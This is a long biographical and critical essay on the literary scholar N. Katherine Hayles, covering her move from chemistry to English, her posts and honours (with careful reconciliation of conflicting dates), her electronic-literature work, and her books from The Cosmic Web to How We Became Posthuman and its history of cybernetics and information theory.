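# N. Katherine Hayles: a career from chemistry to posthumanism and machine cognition

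## The career on record: degrees, posts and honours

N. Katherine Hayles (born 1943) is an American literary scholar who writes about how people, texts and computers shape one another. She trained as a chemist before earning a doctorate in English in 1977, and spent most of her teaching career at the University of Iowa, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Duke University. Her best-known book, *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), is a history of how scientists and novelists came to picture humans as information processors. *Bacteria to AI* (2025) presents a theory of cognition that covers single cells, people and language models.

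Accounts of Hayles's work constantly refer to *literature and science*, the academic field that studies how scientific ideas and literary works share assumptions and influence each other. They also refer to *electronic literature*, which means literary works made for the computer, whose links, motion, sound or code carry part of the meaning. In *Interview with N. Katherine Hayles and Deena Larsen* (Hayles and Larsen, 2026), Larsen, who writes electronic literature, proposes a quick test for it, and Hayles agrees: a work does not count if a reader could print it out and read it the same way.

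*Cybernetics*, which began in the 1940s, is the study of control and communication by feedback in animals and machines. A thermostat, the usual example, reads a room's temperature, switches the heating on or off, and then reads the result of its own action. *Posthumanism* is the body of thought that begins when people stop thinking of the human as a self-contained, autonomous, rational individual. Hayles uses *posthuman* to mean what follows from that change, not the end of humanity.

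Universities and museums now ask Hayles to speak about AI. In May 2025 she held the Albertus Magnus Professorship at Cologne, a three-day visit with two public lectures and a seminar. According to the University of Cologne's *Albertus Magnus Professor 2025 N. Katherine Hayles will speak on the impact* (2025), the lectures covered how far criteria of cognition apply to artificial intelligence, and how large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, will affect human writing and the archive of human texts. The university's programme, *Albertus-Magnus-Professur 2025* (2025), lists the first lecture as "Modes of Cognition: How AI Creates Meaning".

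LLMs are a reasonable subject for a professor of literature because they produce text, and whether a text can mean something when nobody meant it is an old question in literary theory. Hayles also uses a definition of cognition that does not require consciousness, which gives her something to say about machines that most literary critics lack. Her interest predates LLM chatbots. Academia Europaea's *N. Katherine Hayles*, a 2015 biography, describes her plan to study automated trading algorithms as forms of cognition during a fellowship at Durham University in England. She discussed GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, in a 2023 article, and in 2024 she wrote an essay titled "Don't Ban AI from Your Writing Classroom; Require It!"

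### From the laboratory to the English department

The fullest record of the career is the curriculum vitae that Hayles compiled, which runs to about 2018. The table follows it.

| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | BS in chemistry, with highest honours | Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) |
| 1966 | Research chemist | Xerox Corporation |
| 1968–70 | Chemical research consultant | Beckman Instruments |
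| 1969 | MS in chemistry | California Institute of Technology (Caltech) |
| 1970 | MA in English literature | Michigan State University |
| 1975–82 | Instructor, then assistant professor of English from 1976 | Dartmouth College |
| 1977 | PhD in English literature | University of Rochester |
| 1979–80 | Visiting associate | Caltech |
| 1982–85 | Assistant professor of English | University of Missouri–Rolla |
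| 1985–92 | Associate professor, then professor of English | University of Iowa |
| 1988 (autumn) | Visiting associate professor of literature | Caltech |
| 1992–2008 | Professor of English; from 2003 distinguished professor of English and of design and media arts | UCLA |
| 2008–18 | Professor of literature; from 2015 James B. Duke Professor | Duke University |
| 2017– | Distinguished research professor | UCLA |
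| 2018– | Professor emerita | Duke University |

Duke University's *N. Katherine Hayles* lists the same four degrees with the same years, so the order of events is not in doubt. Caltech awarded Hayles a master's degree in chemistry in June 1969, and Michigan State awarded her one in English only a year later, in June 1970, while she was still consulting for Beckman.

The CV also lists one paper in chemistry, which Hayles wrote with F. C. Anson and R. D. Frisbee for the *Journal of the Electrochemical Society*. They studied the reaction in which chromium ions gain or lose an electron at an electrode. The transfer coefficient of such a reaction expresses how strongly its speed responds to voltage, and they reported no detectable change in the coefficient as the voltage changed. The paper was published in April 1970, two months before the degree in English. Hayles had therefore done publishable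 research before she left science, and she has given her own accounts of why she left.

The first literary works on Hayles's publication list, from 1979 and 1980, are articles on sexual disguise in Shakespeare's comedies and *Cymbeline* and a chapter on androgyny in Ursula K. Le Guin's science fiction novel *The Left Hand of Darkness*. Science returned to her publications in 1982 with an article on D. H. Lawrence and the new physics. By then she had spent the academic year 1979–80 back at Caltech as a visitor, on a fellowship from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency.

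*Emerita* (*emeritus* for men) means that a professor has retired and keeps the title, usually without regular teaching. Duke has listed Hayles as professor emerita of literature and English since 2018, and "James B. Duke" in her title refers to the distinguished chair she held there before retiring. A research professorship like hers at UCLA generally lets a retired scholar keep working under the university's name, also without an ordinary teaching load. She was previously emerita at UCLA from 2008 to 2017, while holding a full-time post at Duke.

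That double affiliation has probably caused some of the confusion over dates. Some online biographies have Hayles at Duke from 1992, which is the year she went to UCLA. The CV's date of 2008 is much better supported. An independent page, the UC New Media Research Directory's *Hayles, N. Katherine* (2007), still listed her as a professor at UCLA on 26 January 2007. The start date of her research post at UCLA is less certain. The CV gives 2017 and ends her earlier emerita title in the same year, so the two entries are consistent. The alternative date, 2018, is the year she retired from Duke, and whoever first used it may have assumed that the UCLA post began when the Duke post ended.

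The CV gives conflicting start dates for two chairs. It lists the James B. Duke chair as starting in 2014 in one place and 2015 in another. The later date looks right, because Hayles's Duke University profile links to a May 2015 news item announcing that year's distinguished professors. The Carpenter chair at Iowa begins in 1989 on one page and 1990 on another, and nothing in the CV shows which is correct.

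### What the prizes reward, and when they came

*How We Became Posthuman* won two prizes, one in comparative literature and one in science fiction studies. The first was the René Wellek Prize, which the American Comparative Literature Association (ACLA) gives for the best book in its field. Edward Said won it in 1984 and Umberto Eco in 1992. The second was the Eaton Award. According to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Eaton Award*, this prize went to the best critical book of the year until 2001 and was based at the annual Eaton Conference of the University of California at Riverside. Literary theorists and science fiction specialists do not usually honour the same book, but this one reads novels by Philip K. Dick alongside the history of cybernetics, which gave both groups a reason to be interested.

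The CV lists the Wellek Prize "for 1998-99", while other sources date it 2000, and both are correct. ACLA's *René Wellek Prize* lists Hayles under 2000 and shows winners only every second year in that period. Under the association's current rule, books from the two preceding years compete. If the same rule applied then, the 2000 committee was choosing among books from 1998 and 1999. The award itself dates from 2000. The CV also gives 1998–99 for the Eaton Award, while the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Eaton Award Winners By Category* gives 2001. The first is probably the period of the books and the second the year of the prize.

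*Writing Machines* (2002), which argues that a text's physical form carries part of its meaning, won the Susanne K. Langer Award. The Media Ecology Association, whose members study media as environments that shape thought, gives the award for scholarship on "the ecology of symbolic form", roughly how the available media affect the symbols people think with.

Hayles also held fellowships, which fund future work. In 1991–92 she had a Guggenheim Fellowship, awarded for past work and the promise of the next project, and a fellowship at the Stanford Humanities Center. In 1999 she received a second NEH fellowship and a residency at the Rockefeller Foundation's centre in Bellagio, Italy.

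Three societies have honoured Hayles for her career as a whole. The Society for Literature, Science and the Arts gave her its lifetime achievement award in 2013, and the Electronic Literature Organization (ELO), which promotes writing made for the computer, gave her its Marjorie Luesebrink Career Achievement Award in 2018. The Science Fiction Research Association (SFRA) gave her its Pilgrim Award, which normally recognises a body of work rather than a single book or essay, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Pilgrim Award*.

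Sources disagree on when Hayles received the Pilgrim Award. The CV gives 2012, and Duke's list gives October 2012, but the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Pilgrim Award* lists Hayles in 2013 and the writer Pamela Sargent in 2012. A news report from the time, SFScope's *2012 SFRA Award Winners Announced* (2012), supports the database. It named Sargent in April, before that summer's conference in Detroit. Hayles therefore received the award in 2013. The 2012 date may come from the way the Science Fiction Research Association dates its awards. According to its *Awards*, the association assigns each award to the calendar year before the conference at which it presents it, so a prize presented in 2013 is the prize for 2012. October does not fit either year, since the association presents its awards in summer.

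Two academies elected Hayles in 2015. One was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, whose *N. Katherine Hayles* places her under literature and language studies. Founded in 1780, the academy is an honorary society whose members also contribute to studies of policy, education and the humanities, according to the University of Chicago's *Françoise Meltzer Elected to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences* (2015).

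Hayles was elected to Academia Europaea, a pan-European academy, in 2015. Her CV gives the year as 2014, but the academy's own record should take precedence. The list from Academia Europaea (2015) includes her among the foreign members in literary and theatrical studies, and records that the academy's council approved the new members on 6 September 2015. The academy elects members by nomination and peer review, and its main criterion is "sustained academic excellence", according to the University of Southampton's *Professor Parikka elected to Academia Europaea* (2021).

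Hayles now has five honorary doctorates. In the interview with Larsen, she lists four, from Umeå University in Sweden (2007), the ArtCenter College of Design in Pasadena (2010), the Royal College of Art in London (2024) and the University of Cologne. RIT's *Campus Spotlight* (2026) reports the fifth, a Doctor of Letters that RIT, her first university, awarded her on 8 May 2026, sixty years after her chemistry degree there. The University of Helsinki, sometimes listed with these, gave her a medal in 1997 rather than a doctorate.

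Cologne probably awarded Hayles the doctorate between May and autumn 2025, perhaps in May. In an interview published on 18 January 2026, she says Cologne awarded it "just last month", which would mean December 2025 if counted from publication. But she also mentions the May 2025 visit as past and an essay due in autumn 2025 as still to come, so the interview must have taken place between late May and that autumn.

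Nearly all of these honours come from the humanities and the arts, and the CV lists no prize from a society of computer scientists or cognitive scientists. The honours are good evidence of how literary and media scholars rate Hayles, but they don't show what AI specialists would think of her account of machine cognition.

### Seminars, societies and a prize in her name

Hayles spent much of her career on editing and service to scholarly societies, work that earns few prizes. At the Society for Literature and Science (which later added "the Arts" to its name), she was second vice-president from 1987, first vice-president from 1989 and president from 1991 to 1993. She sat on the executive committee of the literature and science division of the Modern Language Association, the main American body for teachers of language and literature, from 1988 to 1992. From 1995 to 2000 she edited a book series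 on literature and science for the University of Michigan Press, and in 2000 she became co-editor of a series on electronic media at the University of Minnesota Press. Such editors and officers have a large say in what gets published and who gets heard in a young field.

Hayles began her work in electronic literature by teaching it. In the early 1990s she came across hypertexts, stories that readers move through by choosing links, such as Michael Joyce's *afternoon* and Stuart Moulthrop's *Victory Garden*. She applied to the National Endowment for the Humanities for funding for a summer seminar on them at UCLA. The agency funded three, in 1995, 1998 and 2001, each with 12 scholars from around the country.

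Hayles calls the participant lists "a Who's Who of electronic literature up to the new millennium". She is judging her own seminar, but part of the claim can be confirmed. The first group included the poet Stephanie Strickland and Marjorie Luesebrink, who wrote as M.D. Coverley and whose name is now on the career award that Hayles won in 2018. Larsen recalls Luesebrink saying that she first saw Larsen's hypertext *Marble Springs* at the seminar and that it helped inspire her own *Califia*. Mark Marino, later a well-known figure in the field, attended one of the later seminars. Jessica Pressman, who was Hayles's graduate student, never attended, though people often count her among the participants.

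Hayles was the ELO's faculty director from 2001 to 2006 and has since sat on its board of literary advisers. She also brought one of its conferences to UCLA. In the interview she dates it to 2001, but her CV lists the published proceedings of a "2002 State of the Arts Symposium", so 2002 is the safer date. In 2006 she edited the first volume of the *Electronic Literature Collection* with Strickland, Nick Montfort and Scott Rettberg. The volume put a body of these works on a CD-ROM and on the web, so instructors could at last assign them as a set.

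Since 2014 the ELO has given an annual N. Katherine Hayles Award for Criticism of Electronic Literature. Rettberg, a co-editor of Hayles's, won it in 2019 for a survey of the field, and Pressman, her former student, won it in 2021 for *Bookishness*. Such connections are unsurprising in a small field where Hayles had taught or worked with many of the people who went on to write its criticism.

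## Hayles's own accounts of leaving chemistry for literature

Hayles left chemistry with a master's degree from Caltech and a research paper due to be published, so failure does not explain the move. She has explained it several times, usually in a sentence or two. Her only long account is in her 2002 book *Writing Machines*, which alternates chapters of theory with the story of a woman called Kaye.

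Like Hayles, Kaye grows up in small-town Missouri, studies chemistry at RIT and Caltech, and becomes a professor of English. Yet Hayles warns that "no one should confuse her with me". She explains that anyone who writes about herself sees only part of the picture and has changed since the events. Her model is Henry Adams, the American historian who told his own life in the third person. She gives herself about a three on a scale of self-exposure where Adams scores one and Rousseau ten. In *Kaye in Wonderland*, a review of the book, Zervos (2003) also distinguishes the "I" that writes from the "I" on the page. The Electronic Literature Directory's reviewer finds it never quite certain where Hayles ends and Kaye begins.

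The warning makes Kaye's story weak evidence for details, but it doesn't mean Hayles invented her. In one of the theory chapters, Hayles describes in the first person a disagreement with the critic W. J. T. Mitchell, who thought literary critics needed to attend only to words and images. In the next chapter, Mitchell voices this opinion at a conference, and Kaye is stunned. Kaye's schools and jobs also match Hayles's CV. Hayles is the only source for the private scenes, though, and she published them 33 years after she finished at Caltech.

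Hayles also chose these memories for a purpose. In *Material Girl*, an interview from soon after the book appeared, she told Roy Christopher that she meant the narrative to illustrate the change from a print-centred view of literature to one that takes media into account. She said that such a change comes through partial realisations over months and years, which abstract argument conveys badly. The story of a chemist turned critic therefore also illustrates a theory of media, and Hayles had a reason to pick memories that suited the theory.

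### Chemistry at a college without an English major

Kaye grows up in Clarence, Missouri, a town of about a thousand people where the library shares its building with a two-cell jail. By adolescence she has read everything in the library that interests her. She also spends a lot of time outdoors with tadpoles and crawdads, and Hayles traces Kaye's "vivid sense of the world's materiality" to this.

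In high school, only science and mathematics require real thought. Kaye memorises the periodic table at sixteen and learns calculus in a special tutorial with her best friend. The teaching is uneven. When a physics teacher hangs a paper clip in a bell jar and pumps out the air to try to prove that there is no gravity in a vacuum, Kaye goes to the principal to demand the teacher's resignation.

In this account, Hayles seriously considers only science and literature when she leaves for college, so her interest in literature predates her training as a chemist. She ends up at RIT by chance and settles on chemistry because the college has no humanities majors. She loves the work, but every now and then she buys a novel and reads it through the night, feeling guilty.

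RIT's *Katherine Hayles* (2010), the page for her induction into the college's Innovation Hall of Fame, includes a statement in her own voice rather than a persona's. It agrees with the Kaye chapters on the main points. Hayles describes a working-class family and a very small town where she "felt acutely the lack of intellectual resources", and says RIT was a revelation.

As a student, Kaye most wants to watch molecules move, couple and arrange themselves during a reaction, so badly that she dreams about it. But she can study them only through laboratory equipment and procedures, and has to infer the rest. In the laboratory she also learns to claim no more in her writing than she can demonstrate and, after some bad guesses, to distrust generalisation.

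### Caltech and the lunchtime questions

At Caltech, Kaye works among some of the best students in the world and at first struggles to keep up. She then moves from courses to research, which becomes increasingly narrow. She comes to think of laboratory science as 95 percent mundane, exacting work and 5 percent inspiration.

Hayles suspects that her own project is the problem, so she starts asking fellow students about theirs at lunch. They describe their research eloquently and in detail. When she asks why it is important or what it means, they laugh or shrug, as if asking were bad manners. She begins to feel she is back in a small town, where nobody raises large questions.

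This account gives only one side. A student in the middle of a research project may be unable to say what it means because the answer depends on results that nobody has yet. Hayles partly concedes this, since Kaye knows that momentous work is going on around her but suspects that such work is the exception.

Meanwhile she takes some of Caltech's few literature courses, with two unrelated teachers named Smith. Hallett Smith's course on the English Renaissance has such a heavy workload that the other students drop out, and Kaye gets a private tutorial. Much like her science teachers, he values clarity, accurate information and careful reasoning. David Smith teaches the American Renaissance, the mid-nineteenth-century writing of Melville, Whitman and their contemporaries. He prizes ambiguity, and in his classes the point of a mystery seems to be to experience it rather than explain it.

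With Hallett Smith, Kaye could believe that a scientist's habits would serve her well in an English department. David Smith gave her a better sense of how different the work could be, and Hayles says that this first encounter with his kind of literary sensibility influenced Kaye's thinking for life.

A profile of Hayles, also on RIT's page, more bluntly attributes the change to a "lack of enthusiasm for laboratory work", in the profile writer's words rather than hers. Kaye's reason is more flattering, as she thrives on hard work and leaves because she wants to ask big questions. The two explanations are broadly consistent, because Kaye also finds 95 percent of laboratory science mundane.

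### Problems and problematics

The Kaye chapters give the least detail about Kaye's move from science to literature, the part a biographer would most want to know about. When Kaye enters graduate school in English, the difference between the two fields hits her "with the force of a two-by-four". Hayles then sets the story aside because she considers it too far removed from media and materiality. She calls this the most painful part of Kaye's education and gives one memory to represent it.

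Kaye is standing on the steps of the English building at an Ivy League college, evidently Dartmouth. A colleague whose monologues she can hardly follow tells her that her trouble is thinking she is solving problems. She admits it and asks what he is doing, and he proudly replies that he is "investigating problematics".

A problem has a solution, and whoever finds it can move on. In the literary theory of the period, a problematic was roughly the framework of assumptions that lets people ask some questions and keeps them from asking others. A critic can examine such a framework for a whole career without expecting to finish. Kaye takes many years to appreciate this way of working, and even then it only moderates her own approach.

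She also finds Dartmouth parochial. Her colleagues make finer and finer distinctions until they no longer notice public universities and technical institutes, such as the one where she had been so happy. Hayles had made the same complaint about Clarence and Caltech. Three such different places having the same fault is a little too neat and suggests that she shaped the story, though it may also be how those years felt.

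### Electrodes, terminals and a hypertext

Kaye first uses a computer in the laboratory, nearly two decades before desktop computers appear. She uses it to program electrodes, writing in assembly code, a language in which the programmer spells out the processor's operations almost one by one. The laboratory is in a sub-sub-basement in Southern California, and she arrives before sunrise and leaves after sunset, so she sees the sun mainly at weekends. Hayles's one chemistry paper reports work with an electrode, which supports this part of the story.

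At Dartmouth, Hayles takes happily to the early computer terminals, which only let her edit text line by line with typed commands. She tries to persuade the English department to use them too, but a senior professor watches her demonstration for fifteen minutes and then says he has other things to do.

Kaye gets further with mathematics and computer science, where she proposes a jointly taught summer course on computer literacy. Programmers had recently begun to build software from self-contained modules, and Kaye thinks good essays work the same way, with paragraphs as modules, transitions as comments in the code, and the essay's structure as a flowchart. Hayles dates this to the early 1980s, which is consistent with her teaching at Dartmouth until 1982.

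Kaye had programmed a computer long before most literary critics touched one, but her background does not prepare her for literature on a screen. She still reads like someone brought up on books. At Iowa she orders Michael Joyce's *afternoon* and reads it in one sitting, as she would a print novel, following the default path through its links. Then she discovers that she has missed large portions of the text. She makes a similar mistake with *Califia*, by her friend M. D. Coverley. She concentrates on the words, treats the images as illustrations and the navigation as a way of getting to the next passage, and finds the story presentable but no more. It takes her over a year to see that the images and the navigation are as much a part of the work as the words.

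### How long was Hayles a working chemist?

The two texts on RIT's page differ on when Hayles left science. In her statement, she decided to leave after beginning graduate work at Caltech. According to the profile, she finished her master's degree, "began work as a chemist", and only then went back to school. In Familian's *Katherine Hayles*, a conversation from August 2024, Hayles gives an account that could support either version. She says she started her professional career as a chemist and that her serious study of literature came after the master's.

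Hayles's own CV favours her statement. It dates the Xerox job to 1966. She graduated from RIT in May that year and took up a teaching fellowship at Caltech the same year, so the job can have lasted only a few months and was probably summer work. The Beckman consultancy began in 1968, the year the fellowship ended, so it may have replaced that income. It overlapped with both her master's degrees.

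Those degrees came only a year apart. If the English one took a full academic year, she must have started it by autumn 1969, so she could have worked full-time as a chemist with a master's for only one summer. The profile looks unreliable on dates anyway. It was published in 2010 but describes her as a professor at the University of California, two years after she had moved to Duke, so RIT may have reused an older text.

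Familian's introduction calls Hayles "a former chemist", which is fair because companies paid her to do chemistry and she published in the field. But her paid work amounted to a few months at Xerox and about two years of consulting alongside her studies. Her descriptions of laboratory life draw mostly on her time as a student, and she left before she could choose her own research questions. A senior chemist might have found more room for large questions.

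The Kaye story also differs slightly from the CV in its timing. Hayles sets the scene on the steps after Kaye has finished her doctorate, at the end of a hard winter of getting used to new colleagues. Hayles started at Dartmouth in 1975 and received her doctorate in February 1977. If that was her first winter there, the degree was still about a year away. The discrepancy is minor, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact order of events in these chapters.

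### What survived the change

Kaye never gives up the idea that if she really understands something, she should be able to explain it clearly. Hayles told Familian that her training had also given her the basic mathematical tools to understand science, which she used in *The Cosmic Web* and later books. In her statement for RIT, she says she continued to draw on her chemistry for decades while she and others established literature and science as a field.

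Hayles still approaches theory partly as a problem-solver. She told Damiani (2025), in *When We Became Posthuman*, that theories are tools, and that she takes the parts that suit her purpose and leaves the rest. For example, she does not feel obliged to mean by "capitalism" exactly what Marx meant. She called herself a tinkerer and an engineer. Chemistry may not fully explain this approach, since in the same answer she attributed her dislike of being anyone's disciple to her personality, and perhaps to being a woman who did not want a subservient role.

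Hayles's attention to instruments and materials is harder to trace. In her account, the chemistry laboratory taught Kaye most vividly how much can stand between an observer and the thing observed. In the interview with Hayles and Larsen, Hayles complains that critics treat words as if they had no physical reality, and says that her insistence on materiality runs through all her work.

In the preface to *Writing Machines*, Hayles writes that she was still learning how materiality affected literature as she followed the debates over electronic literature, which she discovered more than twenty years after Caltech. Until then Kaye, a lover of print, had taken the physical book for granted. Hayles's laboratory work with electrodes may have helped her recognize the importance of materiality more quickly, but electronic literature led her to consider it.

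Hayles had to unlearn some of her trust in the neutrality of scientific prose. In *Interview with N. Katherine Hayles*, published in Iowa's literary studies journal in 1989, Araas-Vesely introduces Hayles's chemistry degree as an unusual credential for a critic but never asks why she left the field. Hayles says that the conventions of scientific writing contain presuppositions most authors don't notice, and that these conventions reinforce a strict separation between the observer and the thing observed. She declines to tell scientists how they should write instead without first looking carefully at what their writing is for.

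Hayles told Damiani that changing fields also taught her that you have to speak a poem, aloud or inwardly, to understand it. Otherwise the words lose the extra charge poetry gives them. She had already applied this to writing for the screen in 2002, in a chapter on Talan Memmott's *Lexia to Perplexia*. Memmott spells one of his invented words "inTents", and Hayles points out that a reader has to hear it inwardly to catch the pun on "intense".

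## From physics to cybernetics: the books of 1984 to 1999

Hayles drafted her first book, *The Cosmic Web* (1984), during her visiting year at Caltech in 1979–80. She wanted to know why, in the early twentieth century, physicists, linguists and novelists who had no contact with one another began to describe the world in similar ways. Her answer left a gap that she tried to fill in *Chaos Bound* (1990). Her work on information theory in that book led to *How We Became Posthuman* (1999).

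### Fields, fiction and a shared culture

In Newton's physics, separate particles move through empty space, and a physicist can describe one without mentioning the rest. A field, by contrast, fills space. A magnet's field has a strength and a direction at every point around it, and a second magnet changes the whole pattern. Hayles combined features common to several theories in modern physics into what she called the "field concept". In such a world, everything affects everything else, nothing can be divided into independent parts, and the observer is part of the system.

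She found a parallel in the linguistics of Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Hayles argued that Saussure did not need to know Einstein's papers of 1905 to think this way. Both men worked within a "cultural matrix", a set of assumptions so widespread that people in unrelated fields pick them up without noticing and then change them a little through their own work.

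Most of the book is about five writers: Robert Pirsig, D. H. Lawrence, Vladimir Nabokov, Jorge Luis Borges and Thomas Pynchon. Hayles chose Lawrence and Nabokov partly because they knew little of the new physics. If the field concept turned up in their fiction anyway, they had probably absorbed it from the general culture.

All five face what Hayles calls the problem of articulation, which the sociologist David Beer examines in *N. Katherine Hayles, The Cosmic Web and the Problem of Articulation* (2025). Sentences run in one direction, while a field is everywhere at once, and the writer is part of what the sentences describe. Hayles compares this to describing a kaleidoscope from the inside as it turns. The observer can't stop it to record a pattern without losing the motion, and moving to get a better view changes what there is to see. In her reading, Pynchon makes his readers face the problem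 too. He warns that the urge to impose patterns is driving society towards destruction, but readers have to impose patterns on his novel to understand the warning.

The cultural matrix is hard to test. When a novelist resembles the physicists, Hayles can point to influence if the novelist knew physics, and to the matrix if not. She also picked five authors who already grappled with the field concept, so they can show what it looks like in fiction but not how common it was.

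Beer found nine reviews in academic journals, and many of them praised Hayles's training in both chemistry and literature. His list includes one in *Isis*, a history of science journal, although he writes that all nine appeared in literary and language journals. In the *Isis* review, G. S. Rousseau welcomed a critic who understood the physics. Another reviewer, J. Lee, admired the approach but did not accept that literature has much influence on science.

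Don D. Elgin liked the opening but found the language murky, and complained that Hayles had forgotten the main purpose of criticism, which for him was to make aesthetic judgements possible. Hayles was not trying to write that kind of criticism. Khachig Tölölyan's objection was more serious. He wondered whether Hayles stressed what must remain unknown so heavily that she neglected too much of what people do know about how knowledge is made. If Saussure and Einstein shared assumptions, they must have picked them up somewhere, perhaps from teachers or magazines. Hayles says in the book that she has assumed this history rather than tried to write it.

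She conceded this in her 1989 interview with Araas-Vesely, saying that she had "hypothesized a cultural matrix without really looking at what it meant". She also agreed that culture is too divided for each age to have a single matrix. In *My First Book and Where It Led* (2025), Hayles adds that she lacked an intellectual historian's training and should have included the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, whose work she barely knew, but she still would not revise the book.

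*The Cosmic Web* has received far less attention than her later work. Beer reports 45 citations in Scopus, 122 in Web of Science and 558 in Google Scholar, which counts many more kinds of publication than the other two.

### Chaos as a source of order and as hidden order

Hayles told Araas-Vesely how her first book led to the second. Early in the twentieth century, mathematicians had tried to build formal systems that left nothing out. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Once complete order proved impossible, Hayles said, people grew interested in whatever escapes it. This may be part of the explanation, but Gödel's proof came some forty years before the boom in chaos research. Computers probably explain the timing better, since few scientists could have studied chaotic systems by hand.

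*Chaos Bound* was also Hayles's second attempt to describe the cultural matrix of science and literature. Byrne's review of *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) quotes her denial that chaos theory was the source of the wider culture's interest in disorder. She argued that scientists and novelists both respond to their culture and help to change it, which affects the questions they go on to ask.

Hayles distinguishes two senses of chaos. In one, order arises out of disorder. The second law of thermodynamics states that disorder, or *entropy*, tends to increase in a closed system. Cream disperses through coffee and does not separate out again. Living things can grow without breaking this law, as Hayles explains in *N. Katherine Hayles, in Conversation with David Beer* (2025). A system that produces a lot of entropy can contain a region that becomes more ordered, as long as total entropy still rises.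 A fetus can develop because its mother eats and uses energy. The chemist Ilya Prigogine and the philosopher Isabelle Stengers made this idea famous in *Order Out of Chaos*.

The other sense is order hidden in behaviour that looks random. For example, take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply the result by four, and repeat. Starting from 0.300, the tenth result is about 0.04. Starting from 0.301, it is about 0.62. The numbers jump around, and a tiny error at the start soon ruins any forecast. But if you plot each number against the one that follows it, every point falls on the same smooth arch. This order was in the rule from the beginning, so no new order has arisen.

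Hayles argued that information theory helped scientists to see disorder as rich in information and not just as a lack of order. In 1948 Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, published a measure of information with the same mathematical form as entropy. By his measure, an unpredictable message carries more information than a predictable one.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, used the opposite sign, treating information as the opposite of entropy. Both men still measured information without regard to its meaning or the physical thing that carries it. Wiener made this concept of information central to a general account of animals and machines, and Hayles's next book is about the consequences.

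### How information lost its body

Hayles (1999) says that *How We Became Posthuman* began with a passage in *Mind Children* by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In it, a robot surgeon strips away a patient's brain layer by layer and transfers the information into a computer, where the patient wakes with his consciousness unchanged. Hayles could not understand how someone so intelligent could believe this. Then she began to notice similar ideas elsewhere. Wiener had proposed in the 1950s that it was theoretically possible to telegraph a human being, and the characters in *Star Trek* travel in much the same way.

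The book grew out of work already under way as well as the shock it opens with. Hayles published an article on Wiener in 1990, the same year as *Chaos Bound*, and revised it for the new book. She also revised *Boundary Disputes* (1994), where she looks for the origins of virtual reality in the history of cybernetics as well as in the imagination of the novelist William Gibson.

The book combines three histories, of bodiless information, of the *cyborg* (a being that is part organism and part machine), and of the change from the human to the posthuman. Much of the first history takes place at the Macy conferences, which brought together mathematicians, engineers, neurophysiologists and psychologists between 1946 and 1953. Warren McCulloch, a participant, had developed a simplified model of the neuron with Walter Pitts. Their neuron either fires or does not, depending on whether its inputs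 reach a threshold, and a network of such neurons can carry out logical operations. Combined with Shannon's measure, the model made it easy to think of the brain as a device for processing binary code.

Hayles considers this a necessary simplification that helped neurophysiology. She complains that people took it out of context and concluded that thought and code are essentially the same. In *Posthuman Pleasures*, a long review of the book, the philosopher Dennis Weiss explains her names for the two moves involved. In the "Platonic backhand", a theorist strips away detail to get a simple model of the world, as all theorists must. In the "Platonic forehand", the theorist treats the model as the original and the world as a messy copy of it.

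### One coin, two accounts of information

Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities. An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so rare outcomes carry more than common ones. The information per toss of a coin is the average over its two sides, weighted by probability. Each side of a fair coin carries 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, heads carries about 0.15 bits and tails about 3.32, so the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits.

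An engineer can work this out without knowing who tossed the coin or why. The result is useful because it sets a limit on compression. A record of 1,000 tosses of the biased coin needs about 470 bits on average, whether it travels by telephone wire or radio.

But the amount of information is the same whether heads means a surgeon will operate today or only that a friend will buy the coffee. Shannon knew this and said that meaning was irrelevant to the engineering problem. Hayles therefore objects to what others did with his definition and does not accuse him of a mistake.

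Donald MacKay, a British physicist, offered a different account. He called what Shannon measured *selective information*, because it concerns selecting one message from a set. He added *structural information*, which indicates how a receiver should interpret the message, and he connected meaning with the change that a message makes in the receiver. If the patient waiting for surgery and a stranger passing by expect the same odds and see the same coin land, they receive the same amount of information by Shannon's measure. On MacKay's account, the toss affects each of them differently, and describing that difference requires describing the people.

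MacKay's account was much harder to use. Measuring information his way would have required someone to measure the receiver's state before and after the message, and that person would be another receiver, whose own state had changed. Hayles argues that this difficulty helped Shannon's approach prevail in the United States. *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, another review, credits her with showing that disembodiment was not inevitable in the rise of cybernetics. That claim is only partly convincing. MacKay's work shows that a capable scientist thought differently at the time, but few engineers would have given up a measure they could calculate for one they couldn't. His account is more useful as a reason not to use Shannon's measure to explain what a mind is.

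### Three periods of cybernetics

Hayles divides the history of cybernetics into three overlapping periods and pairs each with fiction. She borrows the term *seriation* from archaeology to describe how some ideas survive from one period to the next while others change or drop out.

| Period | Central idea | Main scientists | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–60 | A system stays stable through feedback | Shannon, Wiener, McCulloch | Bernard Wolfe's *Limbo* |
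| 1960–80 | The observer belongs to the system | Humberto Maturana, Francisco Varela | Philip K. Dick's novels of the mid-1960s |
| From 1980 | Simple rules produce complex, lifelike behaviour | Researchers in artificial life | Novels by Greg Bear, Cole Perriman, Richard Powers and Neal Stephenson |

In the first period, researchers compared people and machines by their inputs and outputs. If both responded in the same way, what they were made of seemed not to matter. Brigham (1999), in *Are We Posthuman Yet?*, stresses how uneasy this comparison made Wiener in Hayles's account. He valued the free, rational individual, but his own theory made a chess-playing machine look like that individual's rival. He insisted that humans were more flexible, but the comparison itself did not support that claim.

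Feedback also made it harder to treat the scientist as an outside observer. If information loops back from a system to the person studying it, that person may be part of the system. The psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie and a few others pressed this point at the Macy conferences, but they were in the minority.

Maturana, a Chilean biologist, took it much further. He had worked on a 1959 study of frogs, whose eyes respond strongly to small moving objects such as flies rather than simply passing a picture to the brain. With Varela he developed the theory of *autopoiesis*, or self-making. A living system continually reproduces the organisation that makes it what it is, and outside events can trigger changes in it but cannot determine what those changes are.

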